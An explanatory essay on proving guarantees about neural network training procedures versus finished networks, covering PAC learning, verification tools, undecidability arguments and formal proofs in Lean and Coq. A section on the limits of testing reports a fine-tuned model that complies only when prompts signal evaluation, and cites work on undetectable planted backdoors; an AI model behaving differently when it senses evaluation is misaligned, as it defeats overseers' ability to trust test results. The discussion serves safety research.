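# Proving properties of training procedures instead of trained networks

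## What it means to guarantee a training procedure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by running a training procedure, a program that adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A mathematical proof about how such a network behaves can address either a single trained network, whose parameters are fixed, or the training procedure, which can produce many different networks.

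Most verification research has focused on trained networks. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) lists the neglect of training algorithms among the field's open problems and says they matter because a small corruption of the training data may lead to a vastly different network. Developers also retrain their models with new data or new random numbers, and a proof about the training procedure would carry over to the retrained network, unlike a proof about the old network.

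### Training as a function

Training needs data and a measure of error. In the most common setting, the data are pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is the answer the network should give. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and y as a number, which is larger when the output is worse. Training aims to find parameters that make the average loss over the dataset small. The standard method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial parameters, then repeatedly finds the direction in which the loss falls most steeply and takes a small step that way.

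A toy case shows the whole mechanism. Take a "network" with one parameter θ that multiplies its input by θ, and a dataset with one example, input 1 and correct answer 2. With squared error the loss is (θ − 2)², and its slope is 2(θ − 2). If each step subtracts a quarter of the slope, θ becomes θ − ½(θ − 2), so every step halves the distance to 2. Starting from θ₀, the parameter after k steps is exactly

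θₖ = 2 + (θ₀ − 2)/2ᵏ.

A large language model is trained the same way, but with billions of parameters, and its training is random in at least two ways. The parameters start at random values, and each step uses a small random batch of examples because averaging over the whole dataset every time would be far too slow. The program takes its random choices from a number generator, which starts from a single number called the random seed.

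We can treat all of this chance as one more input to the procedure. Write S for the dataset, r for the random choices, and A(S, r) for the parameters that the training procedure A returns. A run is one execution of A, on one S with one r. A is now an ordinary function that returns the same output whenever S and r are the same. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, automated this rewriting for small programs. For example, where the original program draws a number from a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 4, the rewritten one takes as input a number Z, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes 2Z + 3. The set of models that A can return is its hypothesis class, which in the toy case is the set of straight lines through the origin.

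Real hardware fits this picture only approximately. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, the settings, seed and data almost determine the final parameters, but hardware noise makes repetitions of the same run diverge. One can count that noise as part of r, or accept that A is an idealisation.

How much r matters depends on what one measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of small language model. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large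 swings in benchmark accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data came in the same order and only the starting values differed.

Safety measurements can also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers further trained a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that spread may come from randomness in generating the answers, but a developer who tested only the best of the five models would have misjudged the other four.

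### Two kinds of statement

A network guarantee has the form "this θ has property φ". A procedure guarantee has the form "for every r, A(S, r) has property φ", or the weaker form "with probability at least 1 − δ over S and r, A(S, r) has property φ", where δ is a small number fixed in advance.

The toy case shows both kinds of guarantee. Suppose someone starts at θ₀ = 0.5, takes ten steps and gets θ ≈ 1.9985. Subtraction proves that this number is within 0.003 of 2, which is a network guarantee. The formula for θₖ proves the stronger claim that, for every starting value between −1 and 1, ten steps end within 3/1024 of 2, which is less than 0.003. This covers infinitely many runs without executing any of them. However, the proof requires an exact formula for the result of training. No such formula exists for the networks people use, so most methods for proving things about training are designed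 to work without one.

A guarantee for every r applies to any network the procedure produces, but a guarantee with probability 1 − δ can fail for some of them. With δ = 0.05, a run may have up to a 5% chance of producing a network that lacks the property, and the theorem does not show whether a particular network has it.

Software can do some of the proving. An automatic method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, though it may still fail to prove true properties. For example, suppose a program tracks only the lower and upper limits of each quantity. Given that x lies between 0 and 1, it computes that x − x lies between −1 and 1. Those limits are correct but too loose to prove that x − x is below 0.5, even though x − x is always 0.

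A proof assistant, by contrast, is software, such as Lean or Coq (now Rocq), in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof that somebody has written out in full. Tristan and colleagues introduce Lean with the statement that doubling any whole number n gives an even number. By definition, 2n is even if 2n = 2k for some whole number k. The proof uses n as k, and the checker confirms that 2n = 2n. The example is trivial, but testing could not have established it for every n.

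### Moving the quantifiers

The meaning of a procedure guarantee depends mostly on the phrases "for every" and "with probability" and on what they range over, so two theorems that look alike can differ greatly in strength.

The first thing to vary is the dataset. If the correct answer in the toy example is some number y instead of 2, and the ten steps and the starting values between −1 and 1 stay the same, then for every y, θ ends within (1 + |y|)/1024 of y. Because this guarantee covers all datasets, it can only relate the result to the data. If somebody supplies y = 50, θ ends near 50. If y is restricted to within 0.1 of 2, θ ends within 0.11 of 2. A defender wants this second kind of guarantee, which covers all datasets near a given one, when an attacker can tamper with part of the data. Albarghouthi gives the example of a malware detector whose training set contains harmless programs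 with a silly line of code added. The detector can learn to treat that line as a sign of harmlessness, and an attacker can then put the line into real malware.

Or suppose that y is drawn from a fixed distribution, say a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. Then θ ends within 0.2 of 2 with probability 95%. This guarantee requires no assumptions about an attacker and no limit on how unusual a single dataset can be, but it no longer applies if the distribution changes.

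Sometimes a guarantee can cover most runs but not every run. If the starting value could be any number, no fixed number of steps would bring every run close to 2, because some starting values would always be too far away, but a bound for most runs would still hold.

A guarantee can also bound either the worst error or the average error over the inputs the finished network will receive. If θ is within 0.2 of 2, the output is off by at most 0.2 on any input between 0 and 1, and by at most 0.1 on average over evenly spread inputs. The two figures are close for a straight line, but for an image classifier they can be almost unrelated. An average error of 1% is compatible with failure on every image of some rare kind, and with failures that an adversary can find at will. The same choice arises in the training objective. Albarghouthi contrasts the ordinary objective, the average loss over the examples,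 with a robust objective, which replaces each example's loss with the largest loss over all slightly altered copies of it.

The most studied combination is a fixed source of data, most runs and the average input. This is the probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, under which the returned model's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. For example, with probability 95% over the draw of the training emails, the resulting filter misfiles at most 2% of new emails from the same source. The lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) specify that the probability is also over r if A is random, and that some number of examples, depending only on ε and δ, must suffice for every possible source.

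The simple form of the definition assumes realisability, which here means that some model in the hypothesis class makes no errors on the source. Without that assumption one asks only for an error at most ε above that of the best model in the class. If the class is finite, with |H| models, a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors achieves this with

m = (2/ε²) · ln((|H| + 1)/δ)

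examples. For a thousand models, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 9,200. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the data look like, only on the examples being independent draws from one source.

A guarantee cannot cover all sources if the hypothesis class is too rich. If, for some set of 2m inputs, the class contains a model for every possible way of labelling them, then a "no free lunch" theorem applies. For every learner that returns models from the class, there is a source that some model in the class fits perfectly, but on which the learner's error after m examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. As Sutherland stresses, the hard source depends on the learner and on m. No single source defeats every learner, since a learner that always returns the perfect model for that source never errs on it. A guarantee therefore requires either a restricted hypothesis class or an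 assumption about the source.

### Properties that come free, and properties that no network can show

Restricting the hypothesis class can also guarantee a property of the trained model. If every model in the class has property φ, then every run ends in a model with φ, whatever the data, the seed or the number of steps. For example, many classifiers end in softmax, an operation whose outputs are always positive and sum to 1. The outputs therefore have this property after any run of any procedure that trains such a network, and proving it takes two lines of algebra and no knowledge of gradient descent.

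*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a group drawn largely from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguishes provability by design from provability after training. To prove a property by design, engineers turn it into a constraint on the algorithm, then prove that the constraint implies the property and that the algorithm satisfies the constraint. Examples in the paper include architectures with built-in properties, such as networks whose output never falls when an input rises. The paper also lists penalty terms in the loss that push training towards smooth functions. These are weaker, because a penalty makes a property more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to check the trained network.

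If the proof of a guarantee about a training procedure would still hold with parameters chosen at random instead of by the training algorithm, the theorem is about the hypothesis class. It may be just as useful, but it contains no information about learning.

Privacy, at the other extreme, cannot be determined by inspecting the trained network θ. Suppose one procedure copies the label y into θ, and another ignores the data and always returns 2. On the dataset with y = 2, both return θ = 2, but the first reveals the label completely and the second reveals nothing about it. This is why differential privacy, the standard definition in the field, treats anonymity as a property of the process instead of its output, as Desfontaines and Pejó (2019) explain in *SoK*.

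Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, reached the same conclusion about unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model. They argue that because each training step averages over a batch, different batches can produce the same step. In the toy case, a batch with the answers 1 and 3 produces the same step as a batch with the answers 2 and 2. A model owner could therefore claim never to have used the answer 3, and the parameters would be consistent with that claim. On standard models and datasets, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that reproduced the original steps up to a small error. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore apply to the algorithm. The definition in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) covers every dataset and every subset to forget, and compares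 distributions of parameters across seeds.

### From a theorem to a network in use

A theorem about the training procedure A applies to the parameters θ that a company deploys only if the code that ran implements A. Tristan and colleagues point out that bugs in an implementation can void a guarantee that holds on paper. There must also be evidence that θ came from that code and the stated data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose protocols for providing this evidence. In one of them, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

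The property φ must also be worth proving. Albarghouthi ranks finding the right property among the hardest problems in verification and calls it the least discussed. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people use neural networks to do it. Researchers instead prove parts of what it involves, such as that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. Such a proof may not cover a rotated photograph of the same cat.

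## What checking a finished network can and cannot show

There would be little reason to prove theorems about training if engineers could check any finished network completely and with few resources. Those who favor working on the training procedure argue that checking takes too many resources, that a theorem from computability theory rules it out for arbitrary AI systems, and that tests on a finished model cannot reveal how it behaves in situations the tests don't cover.

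### How a verifier works

Verifying a network f means determining whether its output f(x) has a property φ for every x in a set X of permitted inputs. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lacks φ. If no counterexample exists, φ holds.

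Most work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two such units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is enough to show the methods. It computes the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

One family of methods, which Albarghouthi calls constraint-based, writes the network as a set of equations and gives them to a solver, together with the claim that the output does exceed 1.5. Each ReLU splits into two cases, since it either passes its input through or returns 0. The output is x when x is positive, −x when x is negative, and 0 when x is 0, and none of these can exceed 1.5 for x in the allowed range. There is no counterexample, so the property holds. The equations within each case are linear, so they are easy to solve. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ᵏ for k ReLUs.

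Bound propagation computes limits on the output instead of checking each case. Simple interval limits are too loose here. They place each unit between 0 and 1, which allows a sum as high as 2. The CROWN method tracks how each quantity depends on the input. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the lines for the two units are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property.

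Bound propagation is sound, but it is incomplete because its limits may be too loose to prove a true property. A complete verifier adds branch and bound. When the limits don't settle whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem, for example into the two cases of one ReLU, and computes new limits for each part. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

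### Why exact answers are expensive

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The goal of 3-SAT is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c".

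If true is 1 and false is 0, the clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of failed clauses. The inputs could also be fractions, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding these differences over all the variables gives a second total. The property "no input makes both totals zero" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so anyone who can check whether the network has this property can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

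This network has a single hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to very simple questions, such as whether the output stays below a given number, on any region of inputs with nonzero volume. If all the units are linear, the problem is easy because it reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out.

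In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) concludes from this kind of hardness that a safety check for powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. NP-hardness doesn't establish that, because it concerns the worst case and doesn't by itself imply that the time grows exponentially even there. Experiments are needed to find out how long verification takes on networks that people use.

### What the tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

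The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems with fixed time limits. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound, has won every year since 2021. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

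| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
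| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds. It also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, rewritten as networks, so a particular problem can be easy even though verification is NP-hard in general.

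The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records VGG16 as the largest network in the 2025 competition. Yet the tool did much worse on vision transformers about two thousand times smaller, which the designers had already made shallow and narrow to make verification easier. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify because their attention mechanism multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and then applies softmax.

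The scope of the property matters more. For VGG16, each property covers small changes to the pixels of one image, in some cases to a single pixel, so a proof for one image does not apply to any other. The controller benchmark's properties are much stronger because they must hold in every state the system can be in, but its networks have at most six inputs. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes those numbers as input. Even with this narrower check, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

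Checking local properties can also take a lot of computing time. One of the benchmark designers took six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them robust and easier to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time. On the worst of the six networks, 14% did.

Memory also limits what can be checked. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, using 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor or half that on each of two. They were testing memory use, so the network had random-looking layers of a convenient shape and was not a model anyone would deploy. When they split deeper networks the same way, the bounds stayed sound but became very loose. A second way of splitting kept the bounds exact but saved less memory.

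Language models are hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of prompts proportional to the total number of possible prompts. To do better, a verifier has to exploit some structure in the prompts or the model.

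*BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that bounds the probability that a language model's answer to one fixed prompt meets a given constraint. The program starts with the limits 0 and 1 and builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it picks the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It raises the lower limit when a finished answer meets the constraint and reduces the upper limit when one breaks it. The limits are correct whenever the program stops, but they apply only to that prompt.

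A reported proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. The organisers penalised one leading tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 wrong or unsupported answers. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the overall winner proved 123. That may be a real advance, but the designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. A proof may also fail to cover rounding errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while the deployed network runs in finite precision. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that other software can check.

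### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some researchers claim that no algorithm could do this checking, however fast the computer. They rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem says that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. It does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, it is easy to decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

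To see why the theorem holds for a safety property, suppose an algorithm could tell whether a program ever gives a forbidden answer. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then gives a forbidden answer. The new program is safe exactly if P runs forever, so the algorithm could tell which programs run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies the judge. They conclude that developers should build alignment in from the start, by combining parts proved to be aligned through operations proved to preserve alignment, instead of imposing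 it on an arbitrary model afterwards.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to a single trained network. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it is intractable. For small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ inputs. Finite precision can make the problem harder. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying networks with low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, and computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Even so, verification remains possible in principle with enough computation. The theorem also doesn't rule out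 a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", as bound propagation does.

The question is no longer decidable when a model runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, with no limit on the number of steps. Melo and colleagues recommend adding a counter that forces the system to stop, which makes the question decidable again.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that deciding whether one finite system is safe doesn't help if the system can rewrite itself, because no algorithm can tell, for arbitrary rules of self-modification, whether a safe system will stay safe after the next change. That is correct, but the same objection applies to a universal checker of training procedures, since training is also a rule for turning one system into another.

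No algorithm can decide in general whether a training procedure is safe on all datasets. For any program P, we can define a training procedure that runs P for as many steps as there are examples in the dataset, then returns an unsafe network if P has stopped and a safe one otherwise. This procedure always finishes, and it returns a safe network for every dataset exactly if P runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Limiting the size of the dataset makes the question decidable, but a verifier would then have to cover every dataset and seed as well as every input to the resulting networks.

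Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer procedures to networks. It is a reason to prefer restricted designs to arbitrary programs, and both procedures and networks can be restricted. It does not establish how much a restricted design can achieve. Melo and colleagues' main example of a property that survives composition is that the program finishes. If every layer finishes, so does a stack of layers. Most properties do not carry over so easily. For example, doubling any number from 0 to 5 gives at most 10, but doubling 4 twice gives 16.

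Their other construction is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a default that the judge accepts. This works for every model that finishes, however it was trained, so the guarantee is a property of the hypothesis class and gives no information about learning. The filter also requires a judge that can run during use, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

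### What tests cannot separate

Developers of large language models mostly test their models, since no verifier can handle them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what such tests can establish. An evaluation covers a finite set of interactions. No analysis of the results can distinguish two hypotheses about a model if they predict the same probabilities for everything the evaluator can observe. For example, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model is aligned or complies only under evaluation.

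A model can produce this situation if its behaviour depends on some signal that it is being evaluated. The signal can be imperfect, and the model need not intend anything, because overfitting to the style of test prompts has the same effect as a deliberate strategy. The result holds only if the model is flexible enough to follow such a rule and has access to the signal. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it complied perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation, but not when they conveyed the same purpose implicitly. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can create such a model, but not how often training does so by accident.

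The result limits testing, which is weaker than verification. The functions 2x and 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 100) agree on every input up to 100, so tests in that range cannot distinguish them. A verifier that is given the second formula and checks it on all inputs up to 1,000 finds the difference. Santos-Grueiro likewise concludes that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs. This supports looking inside the network, but only indirectly supports proving theorems about training.

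A training procedure has the same problem. If two parameter settings give identical outputs on all the training data, they have the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Which one training returns depends on the starting values, the steps and the architecture. A theorem that training returns the desired one must therefore assume something about these factors or about the source of the data.

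Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions and for certain kinds of model, that whoever trains a network can plant behaviours that nobody can find efficiently, even with full access to the finished parameters. This is a stronger argument for studying training than either Rice's theorem or the weakness of tests, because it applies to a fixed network and to an inspector who can read every parameter. But the result concerns a dishonest trainer, and a theorem about an honest training procedure helps only if there is evidence that the trainer used that procedure.

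### The case for checking the network anyway

Checking a finished network requires no assumptions about how it was trained. In the competition, a tool receives a file with the network, a file with the property and a time limit. The tool can check the network even if the training code had bugs, the hardware added noise or the developer keeps the data secret. Any of these can prevent someone from relying on a theorem about the training procedure.

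Proving a property of one network is also easier than proving it for every run of the training procedure. In the one-parameter example, no fixed number of steps works for every starting value, but subtraction is enough to check any particular run. If a procedure produces a good network nine times out of ten, it can't be guaranteed to succeed on every run, but a verifier could in principle certify the good networks and reject the bad ones.

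A developer has to repeat the check on a finished network after every retraining, but only has to prove a property of the training procedure once. This favours proofs about the procedure when the same code will train many networks, provided that such a proof is feasible. For privacy and unlearning, checking the finished network is not an alternative, because its parameters alone don't determine whether the property holds.

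## Learning algorithms proved correct in a proof assistant

Before a proof assistant can check a theorem about a learner, somebody has to define the learner, the source of the data and the error rate as exact mathematical objects. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, did this in Lean for one of the simplest learners. In their blood test example, people have a disease exactly when the level of some protein in their blood is at or below an unknown threshold t. A scientist has the levels of n patients, each labelled 1 for ill or 0 for healthy, and wants a rule for diagnosing new patients. A decision stump is a rule that labels everything up to some threshold 1 and everything above it 0.

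The learner returns the largest level among the ill patients, or 0 if no patient is ill. If the ill patients have levels 2.1, 3.4 and 4.0 and the healthy ones have 4.6 and 7.2, it returns 4.0. Call this number t̂. The theorem holds for every distribution of protein levels, every true threshold t, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. If the patients are independent draws from the distribution and

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ,

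then with probability at least 1 − δ, the stump with threshold t̂ mislabels at most a fraction ε of new patients from the same source.

This is a PAC guarantee under realisability, since some threshold matches the true labels exactly. The learner makes no random choices, so the probability is over the data alone. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply because stumps are a very limited class, in which no stump can label the lower of two different levels 0 and the higher 1.

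### How the proof works

Every ill patient in the data has a level of at most t, so t̂ is never above t. The stump therefore misclassifies only levels above t̂ and up to and including t. If levels up to t have total probability at most ε, the error is at most ε regardless of the data.

Otherwise, let θ be a point to the left of t such that the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. If a training example lands in this interval, its label is 1, so t̂ is at least θ and the interval from t̂ to t has probability at most ε. The error can exceed ε only if all n examples miss the interval from θ to t, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

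For an error of at most 5% with probability 99%, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.95) ≈ 89.8, so 90 examples suffice. The theorem printed in the paper subtracts 1 from this ratio, which would allow 89 examples, one too few. If levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and t is 0.5, the chance of an error above 5% after 89 examples is 0.95⁸⁹, or about 1.04%. The Lean version is correct because a vector of "size" n there holds n + 1 examples, so n = 89 means 90 examples.

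Ninety examples is far fewer than the 9,200 that the general formula gave for a class of a thousand models, even though there are infinitely many stumps. Most of the difference comes from realisability, which makes the required number of examples grow with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The Lean proof uses only two facts about the learner, that t̂ is never above t and that it is never below the level of any ill patient in the data. Together they force t̂ to equal the highest level among the ill patients, since that level could itself be the true threshold. The proof doesn't depend on how a program computes t̂, so any correct implementation has the guarantee. The theorem is about the procedure and not just the class of stumps, because a learner that returned a random stump would not have the guarantee.

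### The step that textbooks got wrong

The proof above is flawed because a point θ that encloses probability exactly ε may not exist. Suppose the level is 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and take t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. The interval from θ to 0.5 has probability 0.5 if θ is 0 or less, because it then contains the point 0, and probability 0 otherwise, so no choice of θ gives 0.25.

Defining θ as the least upper bound of all points d for which the interval from d to t has probability at least ε repairs the proof. The interval from θ to t has probability at least ε if it includes θ, so the chance that all n examples fall outside it is still at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Without θ, the interval has probability at most ε, so a stump with a threshold at θ or higher has an error of at most ε. In the example, θ is 0, and a single patient with level 0 is enough for the learner to return a stump with no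 errors.

Tassarotti and colleagues compared their proof with three standard textbooks, which treat the two-dimensional version of the problem, where the learner has to find a rectangle. Two tell the reader to choose a region with exactly the right probability. The third defines the region correctly but says only that its properties are "not hard to see". Proving those properties was the hardest part of the Lean proof. The result was never in doubt, since all three books prove it again later from more general theorems. The errata to one book had already pointed out the mistake in another, but the flaw had survived in an introductory example that many people had read and taught.

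The overlooked case matters in practice because computers store numbers to a finite number of digits, so a program's data always come from a discrete distribution, like the one in the counterexample. The learner in the Lean proof cannot run as a program because it compares exact real numbers, which no algorithm can do in every case. A version for ordinary computer numbers would need only comparisons, not arithmetic, so it would add no rounding errors of its own.

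### Why measurability needs a proof

About a quarter of the formal proof concerns measurability, which machine learning textbooks mostly leave out. For many distributions over the real numbers, there is no consistent way to assign a probability to every set of outcomes, so probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets. "The probability that t̂ has an error of at most ε" is defined only if the datasets that lead to such a t̂ form a measurable set.

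For stumps, proving measurability is routine. The learner takes a maximum, which is measurable because it is a continuous function of the data. The error depends on the probability of a level between 0 and x, which is measurable in x because it never falls as x rises. The formal version changes the definitions so that the learner returns a number instead of a classifier, because there is no standard choice of measurable sets for a space of functions.

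With richer classes, measurability can fail. The central theorem of the field states that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for stumps. The usual proof uses a second sample and bounds the probability that some model in the class does much worse on it than on the first. If the class has uncountably many models, this event is a union of uncountably many measurable sets, which need not be measurable.

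Other researchers had recently dealt with this omission in the textbooks by adding an explicit assumption. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption is enough when realisability holds, and gives a class that satisfies the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. The weaker assumption holds whenever the output is a measurable function of the parameters and the input together. Ordinary neural network classifiers with a fixed architecture meet that condition, so the omission is harmless for them. Gupta checked the main results in Lean, and reports that doing so required putting the theorem in its correct form.

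### MLCert and its programs

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCert, a system for proving error bounds on executable learning programs. The user defines a learning procedure in Coq and proves the bound there, and Coq then translates the procedure into code that can be run. One example is the perceptron, which classifies an input by whether a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant, is positive.

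The bound starts from a single model that someone has chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on m random examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²m). A learner chooses its model after seeing the data, so it might pick one that happened to do well on them. But if the class has |H| models, the chance that any of them has such a large gap is at most

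|H| · exp(−2ε²m).

On a computer |H| is always finite, because each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits.

Because the theorem covers all models in the class at once, it holds however the learner picks one. Bagnall and Stewart could therefore train networks in TensorFlow, a standard software library, without proving anything about it, and import the parameters into Coq. However, the theorem concerns only the hypothesis class and provides no information about training.

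They tested the bound on a network with ten hidden units that recognises handwritten digits, trained on 240,000 images. With 2 bits per weight, the parameters take up 15,944 bits, so |H| is 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴. The network classified 92.5% of the training images correctly, and the theorem puts its accuracy on new images at 77% or more, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. With 16 bits per weight, training accuracy rose to 95.8%, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 53%. Both networks' true accuracy on new images was probably close to their training accuracy, since each did about as well on 40,000 images kept aside for testing as on the training images.

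Those test images also give a confidence interval that guarantees 94% accuracy for the 16-bit network, much better than the guarantee from the theorem about all learners. The factor |H| disappears because the network's parameters don't depend on the test images. The gap between the two guarantees widens as networks grow. For a network with a million 16-bit weights and the same number of training images, the theorem's formula allows a difference of 4.8 between training accuracy and true accuracy, which is useless because both lie between 0 and 1. Bagnall and Stewart suggest PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with randomised parameters, as one way to do better.

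MLCert assumes two textbook inequalities and the behaviour of computer arithmetic without proof, and it relies on a small unverified program to feed images to the network. More recent projects such as TorchLean try to bring more of the neural network code into the proof assistant.

### Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking an action in a state earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find one that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

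*CertRL* (2020) contains Coq proofs that two methods, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the optimum among policies that always treat the same state in the same way. Value iteration keeps an estimate of the total reward obtainable from each state, and repeatedly replaces it with the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the estimate for the next state. With one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an estimate v becomes 1 + 0.9v. The correct value is 10, and each step cuts the distance to it by a tenth. The general proof uses the same idea, since each step multiplies the largest error across all states by at most γ. According to *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022), which describes the same library, a proof rule called contraction coinduction made the formal proofs shorter. Under this rule, a suitable property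 holds for the limit if some starting point has it and each step preserves it.

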